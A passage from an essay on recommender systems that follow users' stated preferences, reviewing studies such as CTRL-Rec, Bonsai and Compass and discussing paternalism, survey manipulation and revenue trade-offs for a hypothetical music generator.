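Several teams have built recommenders that give more weight to what people say they want. None of them generates music, but the tests show how well people can direct a system in their own words.

The simplest design adds a term to the usual score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people type requests such as "Movies with inclement weather" and score each item as follows:

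score = ordinary score + w · v(u, i, r)

The ordinary score mostly reflects predicted engagement. The new term, v, predicts how satisfied user u would be with item i given request r, and w sets how much the request counts. A music generator could add the same term to its predicted pleasure, so a listener who asked for "nothing that keeps me awake" would get the most enjoyable music that fits.

Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spent eight minutes looking for films with ordinary filters and eight minutes with typed requests added. On seven-point scales, requests raised their sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. They marked 16 per cent of the recommended films as interesting, compared with 14 per cent without requests, which was not a significant difference. Carroll and colleagues conclude that typed requests don't reduce engagement, but 19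 film enthusiasts are too few to rule out a modest loss. The participants also rated their satisfaction before watching any of the films.

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) builds social media feeds without using predicted engagement. Fifteen users of the social network Bluesky described the feeds they wanted, and a language model turned each description into sources, filters and ranking rules that they could edit. The users built 36 feeds over several weeks. Annotators judged that 70 per cent of sampled posts were relevant to the users' instructions and that 7 per cent should have been excluded.

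One participant enjoyed being able to like a post without worrying that the feed would fill up with similar ones. But maintaining a feed took effort, and five people left theirs nearly unchanged because further changes didn't seem worth it. Some preferences were also hard to put into words, such as one person's sense of humour. Musical preferences would probably be even harder to describe, because people often recognise what they want only when they hear it, so a music service would need to accept examples as well as descriptions.

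Better questions can help people describe what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people wrote descriptions of their ideal feed. A language model then interviewed some of them about details they hadn't considered, such as how much sarcasm they would tolerate. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed based on the interview, 29 per cent preferred the one based on their first description, and 23 per cent were neutral. People who revised their descriptions without an interview split almost evenly between the feeds based on their first and revised versions.

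Most people will not keep going back to a settings page. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore presents a browser extension that asks short questions while people watch YouTube Shorts. If a viewer dislikes a video game clip after watching several, the extension may offer to show fewer such clips. It then steers YouTube's algorithm by simulating the behaviour of someone with the stated preferences, and also adds or removes videos itself.

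Eight people used Compass over ten days, and seven used a version in which they had to open the controls themselves. Compass users adjusted their preferences 11.5 times on average, and the others 0.14 times. In Compass users' feeds, 49 per cent of the videos matched something they had asked to see more of, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. Compass users also felt more in control. However, their ratings of whether the time was well spent, the closest measure here to endorsement, were not significantly higher. With groups this small, Barua and colleagues could easily have missed a real improvement.

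Compass users mostly asked for topics, such as scenes from a favourite sitcom, and rarely for changes to pacing or compulsive use. A music service that asks about the song now playing would probably have the same problem. Listeners' answers would cover features of the music, such as the guitars, but not how listening affects their bedtime, unless the service also asked about that.

Denton and colleagues want chatbot developers to examine how months of use affect people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. They warn against using retention as a substitute for measuring these effects, because people can keep returning to a service that harms them. For music, developers could check whether someone who uses a generator to calm down can still calm down without it.

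This proposal has not yet been tested. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that diary studies and long-term panels are hard to scale, and that changes over months are hard to trace to one feature of a system when so much else happens in a person's life. Random assignment would help with the second problem. But a result that arrives after six months can only guide the choice between whole systems, because it comes far too late to guide the choice of individual songs.

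### Paternalism, surveys and revenue

A critic could object that such an objective replaces the listener's choices with someone else's judgement of what is good for them. The objection has some force against the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, which always gives priority to the planning self's preferences, even though these can be mistaken. A person who plans to listen only to Bach, gives in to disco and feels guilty the next day may have had a better evening than if they had kept to the plan. Denton and colleagues also note that ideas of well-being differ between cultures, so a company's list of healthy habits could easily impose one culture's view.

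Most of the constraints avoid this by letting the listener decide. She chooses when to stop, even if that is three in the morning. If she has seen both policies and prefers A, she should be able to have it. The rule about distress is different because it restricts how the company may use a listener's weakness, and a lonely person's consent as she tries to leave is poor evidence that she accepts the practice.

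Another weakness is that few people answer surveys, though this is less of a problem for judging a policy than for personalising one. With 1,000 answers from a random sample, a company could estimate a 60 per cent endorsement rate to within about 3 percentage points, whereas ten answers from one listener would leave a margin of about 30 points. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to interpret behavioural data, which is much more plentiful. In their model, if the impulse to continue tends to outlast a person's interest, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. A company that finds this pattern in a small survey knows not to treat long sessions as a success.

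Companies can also manipulate surveys by choosing when to ask, whom to ask and how to word the question. An independent body could select the sessions at random and keep some answers hidden from the company. If endorsement rises in the answers the company has trained on but not in the hidden ones, the system has learned to raise its survey scores without making media that more listeners endorse. The body should also contact people who have cancelled, since they are the least likely to answer a message in the app.

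A harder problem is that the system may shape endorsement itself. The experience-machine studies suggest that people tend to approve of whatever life they already have, so a listener may endorse her evenings with the generator mainly because she is used to them. The encyclopedia entry describes a variant that tries to reduce this bias by having people choose for a stranger who has already spent half of her life on the machine. A service could adapt this by asking whether the listener would recommend an evening like hers to a friend. A stronger test, though still not a full solution, would give randomly chosen volunteers two weeks away from the generator and then ask whether they want it back on the same terms.

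Companies will worry most about revenue. El Malki and colleagues cite figures from Twitter, where users kept on a chronological feed received about 38 per cent fewer impressions a day, and from Meta, where partly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. Those companies had removed most of the personalisation, so the figures probably overstate how far use would fall if a company kept personalisation but changed its target. In the invented example, however, a move from A to C would cut listening by more than 60 per cent, a loss that a service selling advertising by the minute could not easily absorb.

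A subscription service is in a better position because it earns the same fee from a subscriber who listens for 45 minutes as from one who listens for 120, and it pays for the computing behind every minute it generates. It also has more to lose if people suddenly quit, as they do in the model once p gets too high. To detect this early, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many people choose to open the service each day alongside how long they stay. Longer sessions are a warning sign if fewer people are coming back.
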